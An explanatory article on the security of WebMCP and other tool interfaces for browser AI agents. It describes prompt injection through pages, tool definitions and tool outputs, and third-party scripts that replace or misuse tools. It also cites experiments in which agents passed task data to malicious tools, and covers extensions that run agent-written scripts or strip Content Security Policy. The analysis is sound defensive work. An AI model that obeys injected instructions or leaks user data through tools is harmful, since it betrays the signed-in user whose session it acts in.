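# Security of tool-use interfaces for browser-based AI agents

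## How AI agents use web pages by clicking, calling APIs and calling tools

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out a user's tasks in a web browser. For example, when a user asks it to book a restaurant table, a large language model works out which parts of the restaurant's website to use and then uses them. The agent often works in a browser where the user is already signed in to email, shopping and bank accounts. Examples include Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet browser and the browser inside OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app.

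A browser-based AI agent can act on a site in three ways. It can click and type as a person would. It can send requests to the site's servers through an application programming interface (API), as other programs do. Or it can call a tool, which is a function written for agents and published with a name, a description and an input format. Tools are the newest of the three, and web pages have recently begun to provide their own. Google and Microsoft are testing WebMCP, a draft browser interface that lets a page register its own JavaScript functions as tools. These tools run inside the page with the same access as its other scripts, and most of the security questions about page tools arise from this.

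### One booking, three ways

An agent that clicks works in a loop. Automation software captures the state of the page, the model picks an action (click, type, open an address or switch tabs), and the software performs it and returns the new state to the model. In Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP*, Google calls the simulated clicking and typing *actuation*.

Browser agents differ in how they present a page to the model. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath et al., 2025) describes the options: a screenshot; the Document Object Model (DOM), which is the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page's HTML; the accessibility tree, a simplified version that browsers prepare for screen readers; or some mixture. None of them fits well. A screenshot leaves out the contents of closed drop-down menus. The DOM includes nearly everything, but much of it is structural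 detail irrelevant to the task, and it can exceed a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read text and providers bill for it). The paper estimates that one 20-step task on such a page costs about $40, since the model reads a million tokens at each step, at $2 per million. That is a worst case at 2025 prices, but it helps explain why people looked for alternatives.

To book the restaurant, the agent must find the date picker, choose Friday, set the party size, pick a time, fill in a name and press the confirm button, re-reading the page as it goes. *WebMCP* (Menon, 2026) lists what can go wrong: the date picker is one of forty generic elements, the agent guesses that the green button means "confirm", and a new cookie banner can intercept the click.

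An agent can call a website's API instead of using the page. For example, a restaurant's booking server accepts a request with a date, a time and a party size and returns a confirmation, so one request replaces a dozen clicks. This works when an API exists and covers the task, but often it doesn't. Lù and colleagues point out that APIs offer a much narrower range of actions than pages do, and that servers start refusing clients that call too often. They also warn that many sites have internal APIs meant only for their own pages, and that an agent with a powerful key to one of these can bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that a person would meet.

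With a tool, the restaurant's developer writes a function, such as `book_table`, and the page offers it to any agent present. The agent fills in the date, time and party size and calls it. The function may well run the same code as the confirm button, and the booking can appear on the page where the user sees it. According to Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026), offering tools does not stop an agent from using the site's ordinary controls, so the agent can still click the restaurant's buttons, however carefully the tool is written.

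### Whether tools help

*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurement so far of how tools affect the share of tasks that models complete. It reports results for five models from 2025, run with and without tools on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites (a shop, the shop's admin system, a code host, a forum and a map).

Every model scored higher, by 12.4 to 19.6 percentage points, when its tools were APIs that human developers had written for those sites. GPT-5 rose from 36.5% to 49.9%, and GPT-5-mini from 19.3% to 38.9%. The SkillWeaver and WALT systems instead use language models to turn earlier browsing into tools. These tools reliably helped only models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them, and GPT-5 did slightly worse with them than without.

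The human-made tools improved results, but that library averaged 437 tools per site, which sharply increased token use. The agent also took more steps per task because it had to search for tools and inspect them before using any. The comparison holds only within one agent design. In the WALT design, which also gives the model screenshots, GPT-5 completed 52.9% of tasks without tools, more than the API-equipped agent did. A better view of the page may help an agent about as much as good tools do.

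Lou and colleagues describe WebMCP but did not test it. Since WebMCP tools normally come from a site's own developers, the result for human-made tools is probably the closer guide to WebMCP. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group cites a more favorable figure, a 67% cut in computational overhead, but attributes it only to "early benchmarks". The figure deserves little weight until someone identifies those benchmarks.

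Site owners have another motive besides success rates, which is control. Brosset (2025), of the Microsoft Edge team, argues in *AI agents and the web* that the developer of a page should have a say in how an agent uses it. The developer has no say when the agent uses the page by clicking.

### The parts of a tool

Google Chrome Labs' booking demo, *WebMCP*, includes a tool named `bookSlot` that has all the usual parts. It has a plain-English description of its purpose, which is to reserve a 30-minute consultation. Its input format, written in the standard JSON Schema notation, requires a date, a time, a name and an email address. Its `readOnlyHint` annotation is set to "false" because the tool changes something; a companion tool that only lists free slots has it set to "true". The last part is the function that runs when an agent calls the tool.

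The agent reads a tool's name, description, input format and annotations, but not its code. The parts it reads make up the *tool definition*, and the model chooses between tools based on this text. Lou and colleagues call tools largely "black boxes" because the model can start one but cannot directly see the steps inside. The browser does not check whether annotations are true, so if a developer labels a tool as read-only and the function deletes an account, the browser does not correct the label.

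Developers can also make a tool without writing JavaScript, by adding a name and a description as attributes to an HTML form. The form's fields become the tool's inputs.

### Pages, origins and sessions

To see what it means for a tool to run "inside the page", one needs a little of how browsers keep websites apart.

A loaded page consists of a document and the scripts that run in it. Those scripts can read and rewrite the document, use data that the site has stored in the browser, and send requests to the site's server. The browser normally includes the user's cookies with these requests. Cookies are small pieces of stored data that the server uses to recognise the user's signed-in session. A request from a script in the page therefore arrives with the user's authority, and the server cannot easily tell it from one that the user caused by pressing a button.

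Browsers separate sites by *origin*, the combination of scheme, host and port (such as `https`, `restaurant.example` and the default port). Under the same-origin policy, a script in a page from one origin generally cannot read pages or stored data belonging to another. For example, a script on the restaurant's page cannot read a bank balance shown in another tab. The same separation applies when a page embeds another from a different origin in an iframe, a frame within the page.

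But the policy applies to a script based on the page it runs in, regardless of who wrote it. Commercial sites routinely load third-party scripts for advertising, analytics and chat widgets. Once the restaurant's page has loaded an analytics script in the ordinary way, the browser treats the script as the restaurant's own code, so the script can read what the user types into the booking form.

Browser extensions are programs that the user installs in the browser. With the right permissions, an extension can read and change pages on many sites. Some extensions contain an agent or connect one to the page.

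According to Microsoft, a WebMCP tool belongs to the document that registered it and has the same access as the page's other code, including the user's signed-in state. Embedded frames from another origin cannot register tools unless the surrounding page permits it. An agent that runs inside a page, such as a chat widget, can by default reach only tools from its own origin.

An agent that works across tabs may read text on one site and act on another. Any information it carries between them passes through the model, where the same-origin policy does not apply. This makes *prompt injection* a serious problem for browser agents. Prompt injection is text, in a restaurant review for example, written to make a model that reads it follow the writer instead of the user. A model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, and no known method reliably keeps it from treating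 the page's contents as instructions. Injected text can also appear in tool definitions and tool outputs, since the model reads both. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), the notice in which Google's engineers proposed their public trial, warns that a successful injection can make an agent pass sensitive information from its context to an attacker, and leaves safeguards to the agents.

### How tools came into the page

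Tools for language models first ran on servers. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that AI applications use to find and call tools on servers. An MCP server doesn't need a browser or an open page, but it does need a way to establish who is calling. Work on page tools began with this problem.

The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group traces the idea of putting tools in web pages to Alex Nahas, a backend engineer at Amazon. In early 2025 the company had an MCP server with thousands of tools, but MCP had adopted a login standard, OAuth 2.1, that few of Amazon's internal services supported. Nahas noticed that employees were already signed in to those services in their browsers. He built MCP-B, a Chrome extension that let a website offer MCP-style tools from its own JavaScript, so that its tools could use the existing login. Access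 to the signed-in session also makes a hijacked page tool dangerous. Jason McGhee independently built something similar under the name WebMCP, and later deferred to the W3C's version.

Browser makers soon followed. In July 2025, *Web Model Context API*, by Nolan, Walderman and Lee (2025) at Microsoft, set out an interface for web apps to offer context and tools to agents. Chrome had its own prototype, "script tools", and angular.love's *From DOM Scraping to Contracts* (2026) describes WebMCP as a consolidation of these two with MCP-B. The joint Microsoft and Google proposal, which the Web Machine Learning Community Group hosts, dates from 13 August 2025. Brosset's post introduced it to web developers two weeks later.

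The similar names of MCP and WebMCP cause confusion, and Brosset (2026) corrected his own earlier explanation of how the two relate. MCP has three layers: the tools and other things a server offers, the rules for communication between client and server, and the transport that carries the messages. WebMCP uses only the first layer, and the browser handles the other two. A WebMCP tool looks almost exactly like an MCP tool.

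The bigger security difference is who can offer tools. According to the Knowledge Representation group, an AI platform using MCP connects to servers it knows and has registered. WebMCP lets any website the user visits register tools, and the group complained that the design it reviewed gave the user no visible sign that this was happening.

### Where WebMCP stood in December 2026

The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* specification was still a draft, with a notice that it is neither a W3C Standard nor on the W3C Standards Track. (The W3C is the main standards body for the web; its community groups are open to anyone and can publish drafts without its endorsement.) Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, records that the editors cut two of the interface's functions in March, replaced a third weeks later, and then moved the interface from the browser's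 `navigator` object to `document`. In May, the group resolved to begin early review with the W3C's architecture, privacy and security groups. Chrome had by then been running a preview for three months. The Knowledge Representation group objected that the preview had come before the review, while the draft still had sections marked "TODO", and that some members of the responsible group had learned of WebMCP from the press.

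Sources give different Chrome version numbers for WebMCP, partly because they refer to different stages. Chrome 146 had WebMCP behind a developer setting in February 2026. The public test began with Chrome 149 as an *origin trial*, in which site owners register to use an experimental feature on a live site for a limited time. Chromium approved the trial for versions 149 to 156 and tentatively planned general release for 157. That release seems to have been delayed, because Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP API updates*, published on 26 November, still labels the feature an origin trial while describing an addition in Chrome 160.

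According to Microsoft's documentation, dated 2 December, WebMCP is available for testing in Edge 159 or later. Developers can enable it through a setting for local development or an origin trial for live sites. An unofficial guide called *WebMCP*, checked on 5 November, gives version 150 as the start of the trial, but Microsoft's figure is newer and first-hand.

Both trials let a page register tools, but neither supplies an agent to call them. Chromium's notice pointed to several Chrome extensions that already called such tools, and in May Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026) said that Gemini in Chrome would "soon" support WebMCP. Firefox and Safari had not joined. The unofficial guide lists both makers' positions as under discussion, although in June Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* recorded a negative position from at least one browser vendor.

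OpenAI went further and put the feature into a consumer product, the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes support in the app's built-in browser, but not when ChatGPT works through Chrome. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT's Browser* reported that the feature required GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra and was unavailable in Enterprise and Edu workspaces. OpenAI warns that site tools may expose functions that the page doesn't otherwise offer, with new risks of data theft and prompt injection. ChatGPT asks permission before it interacts with a website, but users don't have to install or configure any tools. When they open a page that offers tools, ChatGPT can find one that matches their request and use it.

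## What tool code can do once it runs inside a page

When ChatGPT uses a page's tool, the call goes from the model through the browser to a function in the page, and usually on to the site's server. The browser checks the form of the call at several points, such as whether the tool has a valid name, but it doesn't check whether the function matches its description. The function's behavior depends on whoever wrote the page's scripts, and most commercial pages contain scripts from several companies.

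### From registration to result

Google Chrome Labs' demo follows one request, "Book me Tuesday at 2pm", to a call of the `bookSlot` tool.

A script in the page first registers the tool by calling `registerTool` with the tool definition and the function to run. An April copy of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification sets out what the browser checks at this point. The tool's name must be unique on the page and have at most 128 characters, all of them plain letters, digits, underscores, hyphens or full stops. The description can't be empty, and the input format must convert to JSON text. The page must be secure, which in practice means HTTPS. The browser checks nothing else, so a script could give the name `bookSlot` and the demo's own description to a function that cancels appointments. The draft's record of a tool also doesn't include which script registered it.

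The browser then makes the list of tools available to agents. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), from Chrome's developer documentation, describes `getTools`, a function that returns the tools the calling page may use, in alphabetical order. Agents outside the browser's own software, such as a chat widget in the page, can use it too. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records that the community group agreed to this in March. Google's Dominic Farolino, who works on the proposal, had warned that without an official way to list tools, developers would probably patch the browser's functions from inside the page to list them. The group put off a filter for choosing which agents see which tools.

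The model reads the definitions alongside the user's request, picks `bookSlot` and fills in the inputs. In the demo's sample call, the inputs are 19 May 2026, 14:00, a name and an email address. The user mentioned only the day and the time, so the agent must have got the name and address from somewhere else. WebMCP doesn't check whether `bookSlot` was the right choice or whether the agent was allowed to share those details. The agent's maker decides whether the agent asks the user first.

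The browser runs the function in the page that registered it. At the same March meeting, the group resolved that the browser should validate the input format, the inputs an agent sends, and the output the function returns, but the group still had to decide which parts of JSON Schema to support. This validation catches a missing email address, but not a wrong date or a function that forwards a correct email address to a stranger. The demo's function passes the inputs to the site's booking service, and the server decides whether to accept them.

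Finally, the function returns a value, which the browser passes to the agent. The model treats this value as an account of what happened. If the function returns "Booked" without booking anything, the agent can't detect this unless it looks for other evidence, such as a new entry on the page.

### What page script access covers

WebMCP's *security privacy questionnaire*, a self-assessment written for reviewers, describes a tool's function as ordinary JavaScript that runs in the page's existing environment. WebMCP gives agents a new way to start code that the page already has, without loading any new code.

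A legitimate version of `bookSlot` only needs to send one request to one server, but nothing in WebMCP limits it to that. The function can also read the user's earlier appointments, if the page shows them, or whatever the user has typed into an unfinished form, and send a copy to another company. Pages routinely send data to other companies, for analytics and other purposes, so one more request doesn't stand out. A read-only annotation doesn't prevent this because it doesn't restrict what the function can access.

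The same-origin policy and the server both limit what the function can do. The policy keeps it out of pages and stored data that belong to other sites. According to Microsoft, tools also don't bypass a site's authentication or authorization checks. If only staff may delete other people's bookings, for example, the server will refuse such a request from a customer's session, whether it came from a tool, a button or an advertising script.

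The server's checks protect the site and its other customers much more than the customer whose session the function is using. If the function sends a request to cancel that customer's own appointment, the server has no basis for rejecting it, because it is a valid request from a signed-in user. A check that the user must complete in person, such as entering a code sent to their phone, would stop the function, but few sites use one for haircut appointments.

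A tool lasts as long as the document that registered it, which can be longer than the user expects. Many sites are single-page applications, which change what is on the screen without loading a new document. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the draft, points out that tools survive these changes. A checkout tool can therefore still be available on what looks to the user like a help page, unless the site removes it.

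### One list for every script

The browser treats third-party scripts as the restaurant's own code, so the booking, advertising and analytics scripts all share one list of tools. Any of them can call `getTools` to get a description of the booking tool and `executeTool` to run it. The analytics script could therefore book a table with no agent present.

In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, the attacker is a compromised advertising or analytics script. It can run any JavaScript in the page, add its own tools and try to remove the site's, and it may load before the site's scripts. The browser rejects a second tool with the same name, so whichever script registers `bookSlot` first keeps it. In the paper's tests, attackers did replace legitimate tools. François Beaufort of the Chrome team had reported that `provideContext`, a function in an earlier version of the interface, let a page overwrite tools already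 on the list, and the group dropped the function in March.

Lee and colleagues also criticize the tool list for omitting each tool's origin. Chrome now includes it, but this doesn't solve the problem they describe, because the restaurant's tool and the advertiser's tool would both be listed with the restaurant's origin. The researchers' own modified browser had the same limit. It could tag a tool with its origin but could not distinguish between two scripts that shared one.

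The separation between different origins is much firmer. A browser test in Searchfox, Mozilla's index of its source code, puts a tool in an embedded frame from another site and doesn't share it. To pass, the browser must give the surrounding page an empty list of tools and refuse to run the hidden tool when the test supplies a made-up reference to it.

### What an attacker gains through the agent

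An attacker who can run a script in the restaurant's page can already read the booking form, copy the user's appointments and send requests in the user's name, so attacking through tools may seem unnecessary.

A malicious tool would be a slow and unreliable way to steal data that a script can already read from the page, such as an email address. But a browser agent often has information and powers that the page does not. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides from Microsoft, assumes that agents can take on the user's identity from the browser, know the user's browsing history and payment details, and see several websites at once. A script in the page has no direct way to get the user's browsing history or read another site's pages, but it can offer the agent a tool that requests this information.

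Huang gives the example of a clothes shop, based on a WebMCP use case in which an agent fills in the user's dress size from memory, without the user having mentioned it. This is convenient, and fairly harmless if the tool asks only for a size and a price range. But the shop could also ask for the user's age, location and whether she is pregnant, and the agent might fill those in too. The shop could then build a profile of a visitor who never gave her name. A person filling in a form would at least see the extra questions. Removing third-party scripts wouldn't help, because the shop itself collects the data.

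WebMCP accepts that agents giving away users' information through tools is a new problem for the makers of agents. It argues that it doesn't make the problem worse than tools elsewhere do, and that agents could already give information away by filling in ordinary forms. They could, but a form has to put its questions somewhere on the page, while a tool can request the same details without showing the user anything.

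The agent's authority to act may matter even more than what it knows. At a community group meeting in April, Johann Hofmann raised the case of a bank that offers tools for making transactions (minutes in W3C, 2026). An attacker on another site can't call those tools, because the browser keeps the two origins apart, but can write a prompt injection that convinces the agent to call them. Hofmann considered this close to a violation of the same-origin policy. Huang gives a similar example, a bank's password-reset tool. In both cases the bank's tool could work exactly as its developer intended.

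*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the *WebMCP-Phalanx* team, tested attacks that manipulate the list of tools instead of stealing data from the page directly. The attacker tries to make the agent call the wrong tool, pass it sensitive information, or take extra steps while the user's task still appears to finish normally. The team ran three models on four tasks: a knowledge-base search, a sales report, an online checkout and a driver update. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker's server.

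The experiments showed that agents do hand task data to malicious tools. But each task was a single workflow with its own small set of tools, so the experiments provide less evidence about leaks of information from outside the workflow, which would best answer the objection. If an agent leaks a delivery address during a checkout, the shop's page would probably have received the address anyway. The paper doesn't report how often an agent gives a restaurant something it read in the user's email.

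The risk also depends heavily on what the agent can access. A restaurant's own chat widget, which knows the menu and opening hours, gives an attacker almost nothing that isn't already on the page, while an assistant with access to the user's address, card number and inbox gives an attacker much more. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends in its June guidance for agent builders that an agent deal only with sites relevant to its task, and that it put personal details into a tool's inputs only when the tool strictly needs them. Under the second rule, the clothes shop would get the dress size but nothing about pregnancy, provided that the agent can tell which inputs the tool needs.

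### Whether tools are safer than clicking

Google Chrome Labs calls tools "more secure" than reading and clicking through a page, an approach it describes as vulnerable to prompt injection. The argument is that an agent with a good tool has less to read. In the booking demo, it can call `bookSlot` without reading about forty page elements, any of which might contain injected text.

Idan Levin, whose company published a benchmark of WebMCP, argued in *Incubation* (2026), the public review thread of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), that attackers get more chances as an agent reads more untrusted content in search of the right control. Levin added that a dedicated interface provides one place to limit and monitor what agents do. The point about monitoring seems good, because a record that an agent called `bookSlot` for 14:00 on 19 May is easier to review than a series of clicks.

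WebMCP gives an agent less to read only if the agent stops reading the page, which WebMCP doesn't require. An agent may look at the page to check whether a booking went through, or go back to clicking when a tool fails. Attackers can then use the page's text as before, and they can also use the tools. Chrome for Developers warns agent builders about tool definitions with hidden instructions and tool results that contain someone else's malicious text, such as a user comment. An agent that used only tools would avoid the rest of the page, but it could do only what developers had written tools for, and malicious definitions and results would still reach it.

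A site developer who doesn't want agents to delete accounts can leave out a tool for that, but an agent can still press the "Delete account" button.

Tools can be worse than clicks in one respect, because a tool can finish its work without changing anything on the screen, while clicks happen on a page that the user may be watching. According to the questionnaire, an agent may also skip a confirmation step if a tool is annotated as read-only. If that annotation is false, the tool may make changes that the user neither sees nor is asked to confirm.

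The figures that supporters cite measure cost and speed. In Levin's benchmark, agents working through the page used about five to ten times as many tokens as agents with WebMCP and took four to five times as long. Farolino (2026) cited studies by independent developers in which tools were three to eight times cheaper. These savings are large, if they hold up outside the benchmarks, but the figures don't show how often either kind of agent would fall for an attack.

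Tools made from HTML forms might be a safer middle course. Matthew Atkinson, a member of the architecture group, called them more bounded than JavaScript tools and asked why the experiment hadn't started with them. Farolino replied that many tasks don't fit a form, such as filtering what is on the page or adding an overlay in a picture editor. Developers seem to agree with Farolino, since hardly any of them use form tools. By August, pages in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form tools only about 20,000 times. Each new page has to register its tools again, so these counts partly reflect traffic, and a few large platforms could account for much of the total. Yoav Weiss, for example, was deploying WebMCP across many Shopify storefronts.

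### What reviewers and other browser makers think

Apple's Safari team formally opposes WebMCP, as Grigsby (2026) reported in mid-June in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the main argument of the team behind WebKit, Safari's browser engine. If an agent finds a site's controls hard to use, the team wrote, the site should fix them in HTML and ARIA, the labels that assistive technology relies on, so that people benefit too. The team also doubted that tools would be as reliable as promised, because the agent still chooses among them based on descriptions in ordinary language. It quoted the specification's statement that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior."

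WebKit's objection is stronger for tools than for ordinary controls, because people may never notice a misleading tool description. A developer can also put the word "Cancel" on a button that confirms a purchase, and browsers won't prevent it, but customers see the button and will complain.

Mozilla's position is less clear. In June, the architecture group's minutes described Mozilla as interested and watching. In August, Farolino wrote that Mozilla supported the JavaScript interface specifically, though it had opinions about the design. But in October, Farolino said that work on the changes needed to gain Mozilla's support was still under way, and asked the architecture group to wait for an updated position. The August statement came from one of WebMCP's proponents, so it is safer to treat Mozilla as sympathetic but uncommitted.

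The architecture group, usually called the TAG, reviews proposals for their effect on the web as a whole. Its members have disagreed about WebMCP since the review opened in June. Marcos Cáceres thought it "very bad", Christian Liebel liked it, and Ehsan Toreini predicted that people would exploit it but wanted to steer the work because it would probably happen anyway. Atkinson worried that approval would standardize a new set of security and privacy holes with no known solution.

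On 5 August, members of the TAG raised some of these concerns with the people who wrote the proposal. Farolino answered that most of them applied to any agent on the web. For example, a careless agent can type a social security number into an ordinary form on a pizza site, and Farolino said no JavaScript interface will prevent that. Farolino wanted the makers of agents and browsers to solve such problems at another layer, and said that the W3C's security interest group was sympathetic to this view. Atkinson accepted that the risks already exist, but argued that a feature built into the web platform should improve the current situation, and that leaving the risks unresolved would make it worse.

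Farolino is right that much of the repair has to happen in the agent, since the browser can't detect from a tool call whether a model has been manipulated. But WebMCP's design also creates a security problem, because it lets every script in a page reach the list of tools, and better agents wouldn't change that.

The W3C TAG posted an interim comment on WebMCP on 26 October, which it said was not a resolution. It acknowledged that WebMCP addresses real problems with slow and brittle agents, and listed concerns that the authors should address before the feature ships. One was that users might not know which tools a page offers without asking the agent. Another was that sites might come to rely on functions that people and screen readers can't reach. The TAG left most of the security and privacy questions for a separate document on agentic browsing in general, which it had not yet published.

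## Tools added by extensions, shared registries and agents themselves

The TAG was reviewing tools that a page's own scripts register. But a restaurant that doesn't use WebMCP can still end up with tools on its booking page. A customer's browser extension may add them, or the customer's agent may write a script for the page or reuse one that another agent wrote. The restaurant didn't write or agree to any of this code, and it usually can't tell that the code is there.

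### Extensions that add tools to other people's pages

MCP-B started as a way for websites to offer their own tools, but its extension can now also add tools to sites that offer none. The extension's Chrome Web Store listing, *MCP-B Extension*, last updated in May 2026, shows 1,000 users and advertises that it can "script any website". The project's *webmcp-userscripts* repository explains how a coding agent can do the scripting. The agent opens the site in an automated browser to study the page, writes a script for it, and has the extension run the script in one of the user's tabs. The agent then lists the tools the script added and calls them to see if they work.

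The user's own AI therefore writes these tools, and either the user or the AI can change the script at any time. The repository's instructions cover testing whether a tool works, but not a security review. Outsiders can't easily check the extension itself, because WebMCP-org, the project's GitHub organization, publishes its libraries as open source but not the extension. An old README (a project's introductory document) copied on Glama shows that the extension's code used to be open too.

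WebMCP Hub provides tools contributed by strangers. *A hub for webMCP configurations* (Sælemyr, 2026) announced it in February as a place where people and agents can share tool configurations for sites that don't support WebMCP. According to *WebMCP Hub* (Chrome Web Store), the accompanying extension looks up the domain of each page the user visits in the registry and registers the tools from any matching configuration on that page. The tools can fill in forms, extract data, move between pages and carry out multi-step actions. Users can also point the extension at a different registry.

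If someone contributes a `book_table` tool for `restaurant.example`, everyone with the extension gets that tool on the restaurant's page. The contributor decides which box receives the phone number and which button the tool presses, and the tool runs in the session of whoever is signed in.

The same developer's MoltBrowser, a program that sits between an agent and an automated browser, uses the registry without the extension. According to Pkg Stats' *moltbrowser-mcp-server*, which reproduces the project's README, MoltBrowser checks the registry whenever the agent opens a page, adds any matching tools to the agent's list, and turns each call into automation code. Agents can also create, edit and delete tools in the registry and vote on them. *MoltBrowser-MCP*, another copy of the README, adds that each of these changes requires a key, which anyone can get by creating an account.

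The README documents no review process. It describes the tools as "tested on real pages" without identifying who tests them, and votes can lower a bad tool's standing only after it is available. The README also doesn't specify whether contributors can edit only their own tools. Google reviews extensions before listing them in its store, but WebMCP Hub's package is just 22 kilobytes and fetches the configurations later, so Google's reviewers wouldn't see most of what the extension does.

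Few people are exposed to this so far. ExtScope's usage statistics page, *WebMCP Hub*, listed 23 users of the extension on 17 June. The extension is more useful as an example of what can go wrong with a shared registry than as evidence of a widespread problem.

### Registries and tools that site owners choose

*We built a public registry and SDK for WebMCP tools* (Nwankwo) describes a different kind of registry, the WebMCP Registry, where developers list the tools of their own sites. It exists because an agent normally has to open a page to find out which tools the page offers. The registry can verify that a developer controls a domain by checking for a DNS TXT record, a short text entry that only someone who manages the domain's settings can add. The code stays on the developer's site, and the registry stores only a description of each tool. A command-line program computes a hash (a short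 fingerprint) of each description and uploads the descriptions that have changed. The registry keeps a record of tools that developers remove.

The domain check would stop a stranger from publishing `book_table` as the verified owner of the restaurant's domain. It would also give users someone to hold responsible, but it can't establish that the restaurant's own tool is safe or that the tool on the page today still matches its listing.

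*Give any website a WebMCP interface* (Rowe) announced a preview from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' websites. Cloudflare adds a script to a site's pages, and the script registers tools for visiting agents. The site owner doesn't have to write any code or change its servers. It chooses to have these tools but doesn't write them, much as it might choose an analytics script. Cloudflare controls the script, so the owner has to trust Cloudflare to keep it safe.

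### The page's own context and the isolated context

An extension's script can run on a page in one of two JavaScript environments. By default, it runs in an *isolated world*, where it works on the same document as the page's scripts but has its own variables and functions, which those scripts can't reach. It can also run in the page's own context, which Chrome calls the *main world*, where it shares variables and functions with the page's scripts.

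Suppose the restaurant's page keeps an access token for the signed-in customer in a JavaScript variable. An extension's script in the main world may be able to read the token, while one in an isolated world can't read the variable. But both scripts can read the phone number in the booking form and press the confirm button. Isolation also protects the extension. In the main world, an advertising script could replace a function that the extension's script relies on, such as the one that sends requests, and then see what the extension sends.

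The isolated context therefore keeps two sets of code from interfering with each other, but does little to protect the user's data from an extension with permission to read the page. It isn't a sandbox that limits what untrusted tool code can do.

Some extensions use the main world because they need to work with the page's own code. chrome-acp's *Browser Tools* documents one such extension, which connects agents to the user's browser. Its `browser_execute` function runs any JavaScript that the agent supplies, with access to the page's variables, stored data and cookies, except cookies that the site has marked as hidden from scripts. The documentation advises caution on banking and email pages.

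The extension also asks for permission to remove a site's Content Security Policy so that the agent's scripts can run. A site sends this policy with its pages to tell the browser which scripts to allow. The policy is one of the main defenses against malicious scripts that get into a page. If the restaurant set a strict policy to protect its customers, a customer's own extension could remove it.

### Scripts that a model writes on the spot

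Unlike a typical tool, a function like `browser_execute` takes a program as one of its inputs, so it can do something different on each call even though its name and input format stay the same. The model writes the program during the task, often after reading the page, so a reviewer can approve the function in advance but not the code it will run.

Playwright, Microsoft's browser automation library, has an MCP server with functions of this kind. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) found that version 0.0.68 gave agents 21 tools, including one for running JavaScript. MoltBrowser builds on this server, and its README lists two script functions: `browser_evaluate`, which runs JavaScript on the page, and `browser_run_code`, which runs Playwright code to control the browser from outside the page.

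The same-origin policy keeps a script on the restaurant's page from reading other sites, but Playwright code can open the customer's email site and read the page there. If the browser is signed in to the email account, the code has the same access. By default, MoltBrowser keeps sign-ins between sessions in a stored browser profile, but it also has a mode that discards them. It can limit which origins the browser contacts, but according to the README, this setting "does not serve as a security boundary" and doesn't affect redirects.

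Prompt injection is more dangerous when an agent has a script function. If an agent has only `book_table` and follows instructions injected into a restaurant review, it can make a wrong booking. With a script function, it can do nearly anything the browser permits.

Developers could leave these functions out and give agents only narrow tools, but agents limited to ready-made tools completed about half as many tasks as other agents in a comparison by Bechard and colleagues. The comparison covered 729 business tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. With Claude Opus 4.6, agents that used ready-made tools completed 39.2% of the tasks, web agents with the Playwright server completed 79.9%, and agents that wrote and ran their own code against the programs' APIs completed 78.7%. The ready-made tools often didn't cover the task. For example, an agent asked to order an iPad found it in the catalog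 but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket.

The researchers used existing open-source tool collections without improving them, so better tools would presumably narrow the gap. On ERPNext, where the collection had seven general-purpose tools, agents came much closer to the others than on ServiceNow, where they had 83 narrow ones. But general-purpose tools are also harder to restrict, because one that can update any record is useful for many tasks, including an attacker's.

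### Tools that agents write and keep

An agent that has worked out how to book a table on a website can save its script and skip most of the work next time. SkillWeaver and WALT, the two systems that Lou and colleagues compared with human-made tools, do this automatically, without involving the site's developers.

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage process. A model first looks at a site and proposes a short task worth learning. An agent then practices the task, and when another call to a model judges the attempt successful, the system turns the recorded actions into a Python function that uses Playwright. Finally, the system runs the function, using model-generated test inputs if the function needs any, and tries to fix errors. The researchers ran 160 rounds of practice and testing on each site.

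One of the resulting functions identifies pills on Drugs.com by their imprint, color and shape. Before filling in the form, it clicks "Agree and Continue" to accept the site's terms. Its description mentions this, but a user who asks an agent about a pill would probably never read it. Accepting the terms is a small matter here, but it shows how a saved tool can make a choice for everyone who later uses it.

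*WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) saves each tool as a script of steps. Most steps are fixed, such as opening a web address or pressing a button, but a step can call a model when the page is unpredictable. Where possible, WALT replaces a series of clicks with a single web address that contains the user's choices. Another agent then tries the tool on test inputs, and only tools that pass within a set number of attempts become available.

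Both systems test whether a tool works, which does not establish that it is safe. WALT tries to minimize the sum of the share of tests that fail, the number of steps, and the share of steps that need a model. A tool that booked the right table but also signed the customer up for a newsletter might score slightly worse for the extra step, but this objective would not identify the signup as a problem. SkillWeaver checks its functions for common coding mistakes. Neither paper describes a security review by a person.

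Testing the tools can also have side effects. WALT makes tools for creating, editing and deleting listings, and testing a delete tool requires deleting something. That did no harm on the simulated websites where the researchers evaluated WALT, but testing `book_table` on the restaurant's real site would mean booking tables.

A tool that has passed its tests may still behave differently later. If a WALT script fails, perhaps after a site redesign, a new agent takes over and improvises. This makes the system more reliable, but the improvised actions are untested. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable agent skills, points out that an attacker who controls part of a page can also change what a skill does without editing the skill.

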